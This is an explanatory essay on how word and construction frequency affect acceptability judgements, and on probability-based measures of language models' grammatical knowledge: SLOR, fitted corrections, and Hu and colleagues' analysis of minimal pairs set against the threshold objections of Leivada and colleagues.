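Liu and colleagues tested 48 verbs with yes-or-no judgements from 110 people. The more often a verb occurs with "that", the more often people accepted it, in both questions and statements, and the size of the effect did not differ significantly between the two. They got similar results with 24 verbs on a five-point scale, and with sentences like "It was the pie that Angela mumbled that Kevin liked". They found no sign of the special penalty for questions that the island account predicts, although a non-significant difference doesn't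 prove that the effects are equal. The main exception was "know", which is very common with "that" but sounds poor in these questions, though it fit the pattern in sentences like the one about the pie. Liu and colleagues speculate that "know" clashes with the purpose of a question, which is to ask for knowledge.

Richter and Chaves objected in 2020 that the effect disappeared in their study of 75 verbs once they controlled for verb type. Liu and colleagues replied that Richter and Chaves should have used the frequency of the verb and "that" clause together, instead of the conditional probability of the clause given the verb. In Liu and colleagues' data, the conditional probability had no significant effect once the analysis included the combined frequency.

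Poliak, Chen and Gibson (2025), in *Word and construction probabilities explain the acceptability of certain long-distance dependency structures*, went back to the same judgements and split that frequency into its two parts:

P(verb, that) = P(verb) × P(that | verb)

Across the 48 verbs, conditional probability and verb frequency were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.14), so their effects could be separated. Both raised acceptability, and did so again in a replication with 169 people and in two experiments with adjectives ("What was Mary glad that John bought?"). Conditional probability therefore matters, contrary to the earlier reply to Richter and Chaves, and in English the frequency of the verb itself matters too.

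Verb frequency matters in this English research but not in Divjak's Polish research, and the reason is unclear. One possible reason is that all 48 English verbs allow a "that" clause, so higher frequency only makes a verb more familiar. When a common Polish verb seldom takes a "that" clause, speakers have encountered it many times without one. This is evidence against the combination, and it may cancel the benefit of familiarity.

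In Poliak and colleagues' reanalysis, the odds of people accepting a question were about a fifteenth of the odds for a statement. The questions are rarer than statements, but they also require the reader to connect "what" with a distant verb, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the construction's frequency.

### Three explanations

Linguists disagree about whether frequency affects grammaticality. On the categorical view, a grammar either allows a sentence or doesn't, and frequency affects only performance. Frederick Newmeyer defended this position in his 2003 article *Grammar Is Grammar and Usage Is Usage*. On this view, common words and patterns make sentences sound better because they are easier to recognise and process, but they don't make sentences more grammatical.

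Others, including Christopher Manning and Joan Bresnan, treat probabilities as part of the grammar itself. For example, English speakers can say "gave the person the item" or "gave the item to the person". Poliak and colleagues cite work by Bresnan in which people rated each version as more natural the more probable it was. On this view, knowing which version is more likely is part of knowing English grammar.

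Usage-based linguists such as Joan Bybee, Holger Diessel and Martin Hilpert argue that grammar arises from frequency of use. Speakers remember what they hear, repetition strengthens the memory, and general patterns form out of many similar examples. If that is right, people with different experience should have somewhat different grammars. In *Individual corpus data predict variation in judgments*, Barking, Backus and Mos (2022) compared individuals' language use with their own judgements and found support for this among speakers whose use of one language was influenced by another.

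The three views lead to different expectations about rare words and rare constructions:

| View | Rare words in an ordinary construction | A rare construction with ordinary words |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical grammar | Fully grammatical. Ratings may drop because the words are harder to recognise. | Fully grammatical if the rules allow it. Ratings may drop because it is harder to process. |
| Probabilistic grammar | Good, because the general pattern is still strong, unless the grammar includes a preference against these particular words. | Somewhat worse even if it is easy to process, because the grammar gives it a low probability. |
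| Usage-based grammar | Good if the words resemble others that speakers have heard in the construction. | Worse, unless it resembles a more common construction. |

The *bekommen* passive is a rare construction with mostly ordinary words, and people accepted it 81% of the time. This fits the categorical view, but it is also compatible with the other two. A probabilistic grammar might penalise rarity only slightly, and a usage-based linguist can argue that speakers generalise from other German passives. Appealing to similar constructions makes the usage-based view hard to refute unless its supporters say in advance which ones count as similar.

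Divjak's results count against the idea that people judge acceptability by the frequency of word strings. To know how often a Polish verb takes a "that" clause, a speaker has to recognise such clauses even when other words come between the verb and "that". Divjak concludes that people rely on abstract patterns that linguists describe as schemas or rules, and that knowledge of these patterns includes probabilities. A defender of categorical grammar could accept that people rely on abstract patterns but attribute the probabilities to performance.

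Bader and Häussler hold that people use some sentences less because they are less grammatical. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that frequency determines how acceptable a combination sounds, and that frequency itself depends on meaning, structure and the habits of daily life. For example, people say things more often than they whisper them, for reasons unrelated to grammar. Correlations between corpus frequencies and acceptability ratings cannot settle whether frequency affects acceptability or the reverse, but experiments that change how often people encounter a combination might.

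In 2005 Barbara Luka and Lawrence Barsalou found that people rated a structure higher after reading it once or a few times, even with different words. Sprouse (2007), in *Continuous Acceptability, Categorical Grammaticality, and Experimental Syntax*, argued that this effect should occur only for grammatical structures, since people cannot build a mental representation of an ungrammatical one. He gave people 10 or 14 examples of one type of island violation, such as "Who did you leave the party because Mary kissed?" Ratings did not rise significantly for any of the four types he tested. This supports a sharp line between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, though each experiment had only 17 to 24 participants, and a dozen examples is little exposure compared with a lifetime of never hearing such sentences. Kempen and Harbusch also describe Luka and Barsalou's structures as "moderately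 (un)grammatical", while Sprouse assumes that they were grammatical. If some of them were ungrammatical, exposure can raise ratings of ungrammatical structures too, and the line is less sharp than Sprouse argues.

### Frequency in the labels of a benchmark

Some of these frequency effects carry over into a test's labels when people's judgements decide which sentence in each pair is the good one. Suppose a benchmark paired "What did John say that Mary bought?" with "What did John whisper that Mary bought?" and labelled the second ungrammatical. Most people would probably choose the first, and this would seem to confirm the label. A model that had learned only that "say that" is more common than "whisper that" would also get the pair right, and its score would count as evidence that it knows about islands. If Liu and colleagues are right, the people would also have chosen without using any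 knowledge of islands.

BLiMP's designers asked people to choose between two sentences. Because the same person judges both, it doesn't matter how generous or strict each rater is, but a difference in frequency between the sentences can still affect the choice. Labels based on linguists' rules avoid this influence in principle. But when designers drop the paradigms on which ordinary speakers disagree with the rules, they may remove some grammatical constructions that people reject because they are rare, along with the faulty labels. Those constructions would be especially useful for telling grammatical knowledge from sensitivity to frequency.

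The choice of labels can change how much a model seems to know. Juzek trained BERT, an older language model from Google, to classify the sentences in his collection, and tested it on 150 he had held back. When he trained it on linguists' labels, it called every test sentence grammatical and scored 70%, because the linguists had labelled 70% of them grammatical. When he trained it on labels from lay speakers' ratings, it scored 83%, compared with the 71% it would have scored by calling every sentence acceptable. Juzek did not test whether frequency explains the difference.

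## Can a sentence's probability be corrected for word frequency and length?

"I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" sound about equally good to English speakers, but the second is far less probable because "yak" is a rare word. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016) use this pair in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability* to illustrate the effect of word frequency. They also argue mathematically that no probability cut-off could separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Because the probabilities of all sentences sum to one, only finitely many sentences can reach any given cut-off. For example, at most 100 can have a probability of 0.01 or more. But a language has infinitely many grammatical sentences, so any cut-off would exclude some of them.

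Lau and colleagues proposed correcting a sentence's probability for influences that have little to do with acceptability, mainly its length and the frequency of its words. If that worked, a researcher could score a single sentence without a minimal pair.

### The syntactic log-odds ratio

Their most reliable correction for whole sentences was the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which Adam Pauls and Dan Klein had introduced in 2012 for another task:

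SLOR(S) = [log P(S) − log Pᵤ(S)] / |S|

P(S) is the probability the model assigns to the sentence, and |S| is the number of words or tokens in it. Pᵤ(S) is the product of the words' relative frequencies in a corpus. It is the probability the sentence would have if someone drew each word at random from that corpus, independently of the others.

By the chain rule, log P(S) is a sum with one term per word, and so is log Pᵤ(S). Pairing up the terms gives

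SLOR(S) = (1/n) × Σ log [P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) / P(wᵢ)]

where n is the number of words. Each term compares a word's probability in its context with its probability in general. Information theorists call this quantity the pointwise mutual information of the word and its context. The usual definition is log [P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c))] for a word w and a context c, and since P(w, c) = P(w | c) × P(c), the P(c) cancels. SLOR is therefore the average pointwise mutual information between each word and the words before it, a connection that Hu and colleagues were the first to point out.

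The table shows this calculation for the cat and yak sentences, and for the ungrammatical "I saw a cats". It uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms, and leaves out the full stop.

| Word | Frequency in general | Probability in context | Ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 | 1.6 |
| saw | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 25 | 3.2 |
| a | 0.02 | 0.15 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| cat | 0.00004 | 0.002 | 50 | 3.9 |
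| yak | 0.0000002 | 0.000006 | 30 | 3.4 |
| cats | 0.00002 | 0.000008 | 0.4 | −0.9 |

The raw log probabilities are −16.4 for the cat sentence, −22.2 for the yak sentence and −21.9 for "I saw a cats", so the ungrammatical sentence is more probable than the yak sentence. SLOR subtracts the four words' unigram log probabilities from the raw score and divides the result by four. This gives 2.7 for the cat sentence, 2.6 for the yak sentence and 1.5 for "I saw a cats". The rare word now barely lowers the score, while the agreement error still lowers it a lot.

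The result depends on where the word frequencies come from. Developers often don't release their training data, so Hu and colleagues estimated frequencies from a sample of web text, and Zhang and colleagues, who used SLOR as a control in their work on comparative illusions, took theirs from Wikipedia. In an example from *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (2026), "salt" and "coriander" had nearly the same mutual information with their context when the frequencies came from a standard software package, but very different values when the frequencies were estimated from text the language model had generated.

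### Sentences damaged by machine translation

To test such corrections, Lau and colleagues needed many sentences of varying quality, and they didn't want to choose the errors themselves. They took 500 sentences of 8 to 25 words from the British National Corpus and used Google Translate to turn each one into Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, then back into English. With the originals, this made 2,500 sentences. According to Lau, Clark and Lappin (2014), in *Measuring Gradience in Speakers’ Grammaticality Judgements*, the errors ranged from slightly odd word choices through missing prepositions to "word salads". One original ended "their firepower was deadly", which became "firepower they were fatal" after translation through Japanese.

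Crowd workers rated how natural each sentence was on a four-point scale. The original firepower sentence averaged 3.69 and the version from Japanese 1.18. Longer sentences got only slightly lower ratings (a correlation of −0.13), which supports treating length as a nuisance variable, at least up to 25 words. The raters often chose ratings in the middle of the scale. When Lau and colleagues gave people a slider to say how odd or even a number was, hardly anyone used the middle, so people don't choose intermediate answers just because a scale offers them.

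The team trained several kinds of model on about 100 million words each. A recurrent neural network, which reads one word at a time and keeps a compressed record of the earlier words, did best on the translated sentences. The team also built test sets from Wikipedia in four languages, and a set of 133 examples from a syntax textbook by David Adger, from which linguists had removed sentences with odd meanings. The table gives the correlation between the network's scores and the average human ratings. The last column gives the correlation between one person's ratings and the average of the other raters, estimated in two ways.

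| Sentences | Raw log probability | Divided by length only | Word frequencies subtracted only | SLOR | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British National Corpus | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.67–0.71 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.74–0.78 |
| German Wikipedia | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.76–0.77 |
| Spanish Wikipedia | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.70–0.73 |
| Russian Wikipedia | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.66–0.71 |
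| Textbook examples | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.73–0.78 |

On the translated sentences, the two corrections work much better together than separately. Subtracting word frequencies without dividing by length gives the sum of the mutual information terms instead of their average. Most words are more probable in context than in general, so the sum tends to grow with every word, and long sentences score too high.

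On the textbook examples, SLOR did worse than the raw log probability. Lau and colleagues got their best score on these examples, 0.51, with a model based only on how often each word follows another. They rated each sentence by its worst word, after adjusting for word frequency. They think this worked best because textbook examples are short and usually have one error in one place. The textbook examples are the closest of these sets to a minimal-pair benchmark, so SLOR's success with translated text may not carry over to the contrasts that syntacticians care about.

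A garbled translation usually makes less sense and is less grammatical. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not distinguish syntactic from semantic sources of unacceptability, and add that people's judgements don't either. They still argue that grammatical knowledge could itself be probabilistic, because a probabilistic model predicts graded ratings and no existing categorical grammar does. They accept that graded ratings are also compatible with a categorical grammar whose effects are blurred by performance.

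### Three ways of judging the same scores

Sprouse and colleagues replied that predicting graded ratings is only one test of a grammar. They trained a trigram model and a recurrent network, two of the kinds of model used in the earlier work, on the British National Corpus and evaluated their SLOR scores with three metrics.

The gradient metric, which Lau and colleagues used, measures how much of the variation in average ratings the scores account for (the squared correlation). For the categorical metric, Sprouse and colleagues split the scores into "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" at whatever cut-off worked best, and measured how much of the variation this split accounts for. They then did the same with the linguists' published labels. The experimental-logic metric checks, for each contrast, whether the grammatical type of sentence scores higher than the ungrammatical type. This is a minimal-pair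 test that uses SLOR, averaged over eight examples of each type, instead of raw probability.

Sprouse and colleagues used 150 contrasts from *Linguistic Inquiry*, about 100 from Adger's textbook, and all 120 orders of the words in "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". For the word orders, people saw two at a time and chose the better one. The researchers converted 28,560 such choices into a ranking with the Elo system, which is also used to rank chess players. Three orders ranked above Chomsky's own, including "green colorless ideas sleep furiously".

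| Material | Gradient: variation explained by models | Categorical: explained by models | Categorical: explained by linguists' labels | Contrasts the models got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal examples | 13–15% | 14–18% | 61% | 23–24% |
| Textbook examples | 27–31% | 26–29% | 75% | 12–15% |
| 120 word orders | 10–20% | not tested | not tested | 12–35% |

Sprouse and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. On the journal and textbook examples, the models explain 13% to 31% of the gradience, which categorical grammars aren't designed to explain. But the models explain 43 to 49 percentage points less than the labels do on the categorical metric, and they get 12% to 35% of the contrasts wrong across the three sets.

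All 120 orders have the same length and the same words, so SLOR ranks them exactly as raw probability does. In comparisons between Chomsky's order and each of the others, the trigram model got 35% wrong and the recurrent network 12%, so using a better model lowered the error rate even though SLOR could not.

The 43 to 49 points are the obvious weakness in the trade-off. Lappin and Lau, in *Gradient Probabilistic Models vs Categorical Grammars*, object that the "binary grammar" in this comparison is only a list of linguists' judgements. Comparing it with ratings shows how well some people's judgements predict other people's, and no one has written a categorical grammar that could be tested the same way. Sprouse and colleagues had already called the comparison "a bit circular" for the journal examples and presented it as an upper bound.

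Lappin and Lau suggest treating the labels as a ceiling and dividing the network's correlations by it. This gives 0.56 for the journal and 0.58 for the textbook. They use a ceiling of 0.71 for the journal, but Sprouse and colleagues report 0.78, which lowers the result to about 0.51.

The objection to the categorical comparison is a good one, but it does not explain the contrasts the models got wrong. Sprouse and colleagues counted only journal and textbook contrasts that ordinary speakers had confirmed, so when the models got one wrong, they disagreed with those speakers as well as with linguists. The models' errors included contrasts in agreement, ellipsis and long-distance dependencies. Still, the network got 76% of the journal contrasts right, although its scores explained only 13% of the variation among the same sentences taken individually.

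These models are now outdated. As late as 2019, *Do we need neural models to explain human judgments of acceptability?* reported that, on essays by non-native speakers, a model based on four-word sequences predicted ratings as well as neural models did (0.528 against 0.527). The low scores in both studies are evidence about those models and don't show that language models in general fail at these contrasts.

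### Fitting the correction to the model

SLOR makes the same correction for every model. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, tested whether that is justified by letting the strength of each correction vary:

acceptability ∝ (p − βu + γ) / ℓ

Here p is the sentence's log probability, u is the sum of its tokens' log frequencies, ℓ is its length in tokens, and ∝ means "proportional to". β sets how much of u to subtract, and γ adjusts for length. SLOR is the special case where β is 1 and γ is 0.

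Tjuatja and colleagues fitted β and γ for each model by linear regression on human ratings of 1,450 sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry*. They tested Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion. Both families are transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Both were trained on about 300 billion tokens, roughly 3,000 times as much text as the models of Lau and colleagues.

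They fitted the formula on four-fifths of the sentences and tested it on the rest. For the two largest Pythia models, the formula's correlation with human ratings was up to 0.33 higher than that of raw log probability and 0.17 higher than that of SLOR. The reported gains imply correlations of roughly 0.33 for raw log probability, 0.49 for SLOR and 0.66 for the formula. This is still well below the 0.86 correlation between the ratings of two random halves of the human raters.

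Most of the improvement came from the length term. The best γ was positive for every model, so SLOR favours long sentences too much. With γ at 10, about the value found for Pythia, a sentence of five tokens gains 2 points and a sentence of twenty gains 0.5. One likely reason for the bias is that the first words of any sentence have little context to make them predictable, and their low probability lowers the average less in a long sentence.

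The best β was below 1 for every model, so SLOR also subtracts too much for word frequency, and β fell as models got larger. Tjuatja and colleagues propose that β fell because larger models make better use of context to predict rare words. For example, a good model might give "yak" a probability of 0.05 after "In Tibet she milked a". Subtracting the log of the word's general frequency, 0.0000002, from the log of that probability gives the word 12.4 points, compared with 3.4 in "I saw a yak", though the sentence is no more grammatical. To check the explanation, they measured how strongly each Pythia model's predictions depended on a token's general frequency, over about 100 million tokens of text. The dependence was generally weaker in the larger models, which also had a lower β.

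The value of β also depends on the people who gave the ratings. If rare words make sentences sound slightly worse to people too, the regression will leave in some of the frequency effect because it helps predict the ratings. So a β below 1 doesn't by itself show that a model's probabilities are less affected by frequency than SLOR assumes. The decline in β with model size is better evidence, since the ratings were the same for every model. Because the formula is fitted to ratings, a higher correlation shows that it predicts acceptability better, but not necessarily that it measures grammar better.

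Other results point to a milder correction. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reports that for BERT and XLNet, two transformers that use the words on both sides of a gap, the best score in a 2020 study divided the log probability by ((5 + |S|)/6)^0.8 and did not correct for word frequency. This divisor grows more slowly than sentence length, increasing by only about half when a sentence goes from 10 words to 20. The score's correlations with human ratings were between 0.70 and 0.74. Lappin also describes a 2026 study by Jang and colleagues, who used machine-translated sentences from web pages published after the models' training. The length-normalised or otherwise "normalised" log probabilities of their open models had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.79 with human ratings.

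 Lappin doesn't break down how much of that comes from the normalisation.

### What a correction for word frequency leaves in

SLOR corrects only for sentence length and the frequencies of single words. If two sentences contain the same words, their lengths and summed log frequencies are equal, so their SLOR scores differ by the difference in their raw log probabilities divided by the number of words. For example, "The yak drank the milk" and "The milk drank the yak" are both grammatical, but a good model will give the second a much lower probability, and therefore a lower SLOR, because milk doesn't drink.

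SLOR also doesn't remove the effect of a construction's frequency. "I have never seen a yak" and "Never have I seen a yak" use the same six words, and both are grammatical, but people use the second pattern much less. If a model makes the second sentence 20 times less probable, its log probability is lower by 3 and its SLOR by 0.5. That is over 40% of the 1.2-point difference between "I saw a cat" and "I saw a cats" in the invented example. Fitting β and γ doesn't change the 0.5 difference, because u and ℓ are the same for both sentences.

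Common word combinations can even raise the score. If "Angeles" makes up 0.005% of a corpus but has a probability of 0.9 after "Los", it contributes 9.8 points to the sum, far more than any word in the table. A sentence that mentions Los Angeles will tend to score higher than one that mentions Paris, even though neither is more grammatical.

Subtracting these influences as well would require an estimate of how probable a sentence's content and construction are, apart from whether the sentence is grammatical, and word counts can't provide that estimate. Hu and colleagues tried SLOR and four other scores, including raw log probability, on unpaired sentences. Under every score, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time.

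## Why can comparing two matched sentences work when a single probability does not?

The second sentence in a minimal pair can provide an estimate of how probable the first sentence's content and construction are, which word counts can't. If the two sentences share both, rare content or a rare construction should make them equally improbable. Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen relied on this idea in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018). They expected a model to assign a higher probability to "The author laughs" than to "The author laugh", but not to give ungrammatical sentences a probability of zero. For years researchers justified such comparisons briefly and informally, until Hu and colleagues worked out the probability theory behind them.

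### Messages and errors

Their analysis starts from how a sentence gets into a corpus. A speaker has a message to express, and either follows the grammar in expressing it or makes an error. The probability of a string adds up all the ways in which it could have come about:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here s is the string and m is a message. The variable g is 1 if the speaker follows the grammar and 0 if the speaker makes an error, and the sum runs over all messages and both values of g. P(m) is the probability that someone expresses this message, P(g | m) is the probability that they follow the grammar (or make an error) when expressing it, and P(s | m, g) is the probability that they then produce this string.

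Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one grammatical string, and each grammatical string exactly one message. They count the choice of wording as part of the message, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" express different messages even though they describe the same event. The probability of a message therefore depends on how common its words and construction are, as well as how likely people are to talk about such an event. A string is grammatical if it is the correct expression of some message, and ungrammatical otherwise.

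The analysis also needs a model of errors. A speaker who makes an error usually says something close to the correct string, so Hu and colleagues measure how many errors separate the two. At each step, the speaker makes an error with a small probability ε (epsilon), and there are K different errors to make, which the formula treats as equally likely. If a string is d errors away from the correct expression of m, the probability that a speaker with that message produces it is about

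(1 − ε) × (ε/K)^d

where 1 − ε is the probability of making no further error. With ε at 1% and K at 10, one particular error has a probability of about one in a thousand, and two particular errors together about one in a million.

Hu and colleagues use these pieces to define a minimal pair. The grammatical string s is the correct expression of a message m. The ungrammatical string s′ is only one error away from s and is almost certainly a failed attempt to express the same message, which they write as P(m | s′, g = 0) > 1 − δ for some small δ. The definition depends on what the speaker was trying to say, so two strings can differ by a single letter and still not be a minimal pair.

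### How the message cancels out

The derivation is short. A grammatical string s can arise in two ways, as the correct expression of its own message m or as a botched expression of some other message. Botched expressions that happen to produce exactly s are rare enough to ignore, which leaves

P(s) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m)

The ungrammatical string s′ is not the correct expression of anything, so it can arise only through an error. By the definition of a minimal pair, the speaker was almost certainly trying to express m and made one error:

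P(s′) ≈ (1 − ε) × (ε/K) × P(m)

Taking logarithms and subtracting gives the margin:

log P(s) − log P(s′) ≈ log (K/ε)

P(m) appears in both probabilities, so it has dropped out. The margin depends only on how unlikely the error is.

The table applies this to a common message and a rare one, using invented message probabilities, ε = 1% and K = 10. It omits the factor 1 − ε, which is close to one.

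| Message | P(m) | Grammatical string | Its probability | Ungrammatical string | Its probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10⁻⁸ | He drank the milk | 10⁻⁸ | Him drank the milk | 10⁻¹¹ | 6.9 |
| Rare | 10⁻¹² | He milked the yak | 10⁻¹² | Him milked the yak | 10⁻¹⁵ | 6.9 |

The grammatical yak sentence is 10,000 times less probable than the grammatical milk sentence, but each is more probable than its ungrammatical partner by the same margin. The ungrammatical "Him drank the milk" is ten times more probable than the grammatical "He milked the yak", so no probability cut-off can separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. Comparing the two sentences in each row still identifies the grammatical one both times.

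Part of this result is true by definition. Each grammatical string has its own message, so the probability of a message is essentially another name for the probability of its grammatical string. The substantive claim is that the ungrammatical string's probability should be a roughly fixed fraction of its grammatical partner's.

### Why GPT-2 prefers "The moon emerge"

Hu and colleagues illustrate the analysis with the eight strings that result from choosing "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". Because Earth has only one moon, "The moon emerges" should be the most probable message of the three and "The moons emerge" the least. GPT-2 on average gives the grammatical strings higher probabilities than the ungrammatical ones, but it also tends to favour strings with "moon" over those with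 "moons". This is why it gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge".

"The moon emerge" is one change away from both "The moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". Suppose the message about one moon has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the message about several moons 10⁻¹². At the same error rate as before, speakers who meant one moon contribute 10⁻¹¹ to the probability of "The moon emerge", and speakers who meant several contribute 10⁻¹⁵. The total is about ten times the probability of "The moons emerge", which matches the direction of GPT-2's preference. But "The moon emerge" is still a thousand times less probable than "The moon emerges", which its speakers were almost certainly trying to say.

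So by the strict definition, "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" are not a minimal pair. Hu and colleagues count them among seven minimal pairs in the eight strings because they check only that the two strings differ by one change. But an ungrammatical string can have only one almost certain message, so no more than five pairs can qualify. Futrell's comparison of "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" with "The key to the cabinets are rusty" has the same weakness, because someone who says the second may well have a single key in mind.

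The difference in message can be more obvious when the subject changes. In another of Hu and colleagues' examples, "Cordelia went to the store herself" is paired with the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself". Sentences about "he" are far more common than sentences about anyone called Cordelia, so a model that preferred the second sentence might still have learned the rule for "herself". Hu and colleagues conclude that loosely matched pairs can underestimate what a model knows.

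The moons example also has a problem that better matching can't fix. "The moons emerges" is one change away from both its natural grammatical partner, "The moons emerge", and the far more probable "The moon emerges". On the same invented numbers, it too therefore gets a probability of 10⁻¹¹, ten times that of its partner. The problem comes from treating all errors as equally likely, when someone who means one moon is surely less likely to add an "s" to the noun than to drop one from the verb. Hu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the total probability of the messages one error away from s′ is a constant multiple of P(m). The multiple is about 10,000 here and about one for "Him drank the milk".

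### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 pairs. For English, they used BLiMP, two SCaMP sets of 67,000 pairs each (one with plausible sentences and one with implausible ones), and smaller sets. For Chinese, they used two sets totaling about 75,000 pairs. They tested GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B on the English pairs, and Chinese versions of GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B on the Chinese pairs.

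Hu and colleagues predicted that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair would rise and fall together, because both contain log P(m). If only grammaticality mattered, all ungrammatical strings would have the same tiny probability, however common their messages were. They also predicted a weaker correlation when the two sentences differ more in meaning. They measured that difference with a separate model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. Both predictions held in both languages.

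This is a fairly weak test of the theory, though. The sentences in a pair share most of their words and are usually about the same length, so even a model that only multiplied word frequencies would give them correlated probabilities. Pairs that differ more in meaning probably also share fewer words, which would weaken the correlation even if messages played no role.

Their next prediction concerned people. Suppose that a sentence's acceptability depends on how plausible its message is and on how badly the wording departs from the grammar:

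acceptability of s ≈ a × log P(m)

acceptability of s′ ≈ a × log P(m) − b × log (K/ε)

where a and b are the weights of the two influences. Subtracting again removes the message and leaves b × log (K/ε), which is the model's margin multiplied by b. A model's margins should therefore be larger on pairs where people see a bigger difference. This requires some errors to be rarer than others, and people to find the rarer ones worse. If every error were equally rare, all margins would be the same and there would be nothing to correlate.

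Hu and colleagues tested this with existing ratings for 1,883 English pairs from *Linguistic Inquiry* and 213 Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook. Some of the original pairs were poorly matched, such as one that put "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence" with a sentence about apples falling to a lower deck. So they dropped roughly the quarter of pairs whose wording differed most. On the remaining pairs, the margins correlated with the rating differences in both languages.

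That correlation should also have weakened as the two sentences grew further apart in meaning. It did in English but not clearly in Chinese. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs varied too little in how closely they matched, that Chinese speakers' judgements may reflect somewhat different factors, or that the model measuring similarity of meaning was worse in Chinese. Another likely reason is that only about 160 Chinese pairs remained after filtering. Dividing them into ten groups by similarity leaves about 16 in each, too few for a reliable correlation.

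The last prediction was that probability might separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings poorly once they are no longer in pairs. A common measure of separation is the AUC, the chance that a random grammatical string scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 is perfect. If g is the grammatical string and u the ungrammatical one, with messages m₁ and m₂, then g is more probable when

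log P(m₁) − log P(m₂) > −log (K/ε)

In a minimal pair, m₁ and m₂ are the same message, so the left side is zero and the grammatical string always has the higher probability. When the two strings are drawn at random from a pool of minimal pairs, the left side is as likely to be positive as negative. The grammatical string g still has an advantage of log (K/ε), but an ungrammatical string with a much more common message can have a higher probability. If the log probabilities of messages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, an advantage of 6.9 gives an AUC of 0.84. With a standard deviation of 10, the AUC falls to 0.69, although the model still ranks every pair correctly.

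When strings don't come from pairs, the ungrammatical ones may even express more common messages on average, which could push the AUC below 0.5. This may have happened in the Russian collection where Llama-3.1-8B scored 46%.

On five pooled English sets, the AUC never rose above 0.75, even with SLOR, while accuracy on pairs was about 80%. This fits the prediction of "potentially poor" separation, but so would almost any AUC above 0.5. The difference between the two results is also modest. The Dutch results of Wang and colleagues show the benefit of matching more clearly, since pairing raised the figure by 22 percentage points.

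Hu and colleagues call the overlap counterintuitive because language models almost always write grammatical sentences. Their formula largely explains it. If ε is 1%, the correct string for each message gets 99% of that message's probability, so a model generating text at random will produce an error only about once in a hundred sentences. But an ungrammatical string for a very common message can still be far more probable than a grammatical string for a rare one.

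The 80% is harder to interpret. The formula predicts a positive margin on every true minimal pair, so in the other 20%, either the pairs were badly matched or the models had not learned the contrast. We can't tell which from the formula alone. To attribute these errors to bad matching, one would need to show that, in the particular pairs a model got wrong, the ungrammatical sentence suggests a more common message than the grammatical one.

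### Should there be a threshold?

In *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) object to the method because people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another. They also hold that grammaticality is not a matter of degree, because a sentence either violates a rule or it doesn't. If probability were informative about grammaticality, they argue, a surprisal threshold would separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In their view, a model that needs a comparison to tell them apart differs from people in an important way.

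The three had looked for such a threshold in *Reply to Hu et al*, a short response to an article in which Hu and colleagues reported near-perfect results on minimal pairs. For two versions of GPT-3, the best possible threshold classified only 60% and 58% of the sentences correctly. In the longer article, Leivada and colleagues repeated the analysis for 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on BLiMP and a set of their own. The best thresholds classified between 55% and 61% of the sentences correctly.

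Hu and colleagues reply that their analysis predicts this. The invented numbers above support them. With a margin of 6.9 on every pair and a standard deviation of 10 in the messages' log probabilities, the best threshold would classify only about 64% of the strings correctly, even though the model gets every pair right. Threshold accuracy close to 60% therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a consistent preference for grammatical sentences. Similarly, weighing a suitcase once won't tell anyone whether it contains a particular book, but weighing it with and without the book will show that the scales can detect the difference.

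Hu and colleagues also argue that a test should suit whoever takes it, and that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. This part of their reply is less convincing, because Leivada and colleagues were disputing the claim that models have human-like grammatical abilities, and judging single sentences is one of those abilities. A test that leaves it out can't show that models' grammatical abilities are human-like.

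But the human standard is lower than the objection implies. In *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, people who judged single sentences were right 76.1% of the time, and GPT-4, which answered the same questions in words, was right 80.3% of the time. Juzek's lay raters also disagreed with linguists' labels on about one sentence in six. People do much better than 55% to 61%, but things other than grammar also affect their judgements of single sentences. A model can also have information about single sentences even when its probabilities provide no threshold for separating them. Wang and colleagues separated them better by using the model's internal activations.

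Another version of the objection doesn't depend on thresholds. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, compare minimal pairs to diagnosing post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) with a questionnaire about life satisfaction. Someone known to have PTSD will probably report less satisfaction than someone known not to have it. Yet a low score doesn't diagnose PTSD, because people are dissatisfied for many reasons. In their view, if a test contains only grammatical violations, high surprisal will inevitably go with ungrammaticality.

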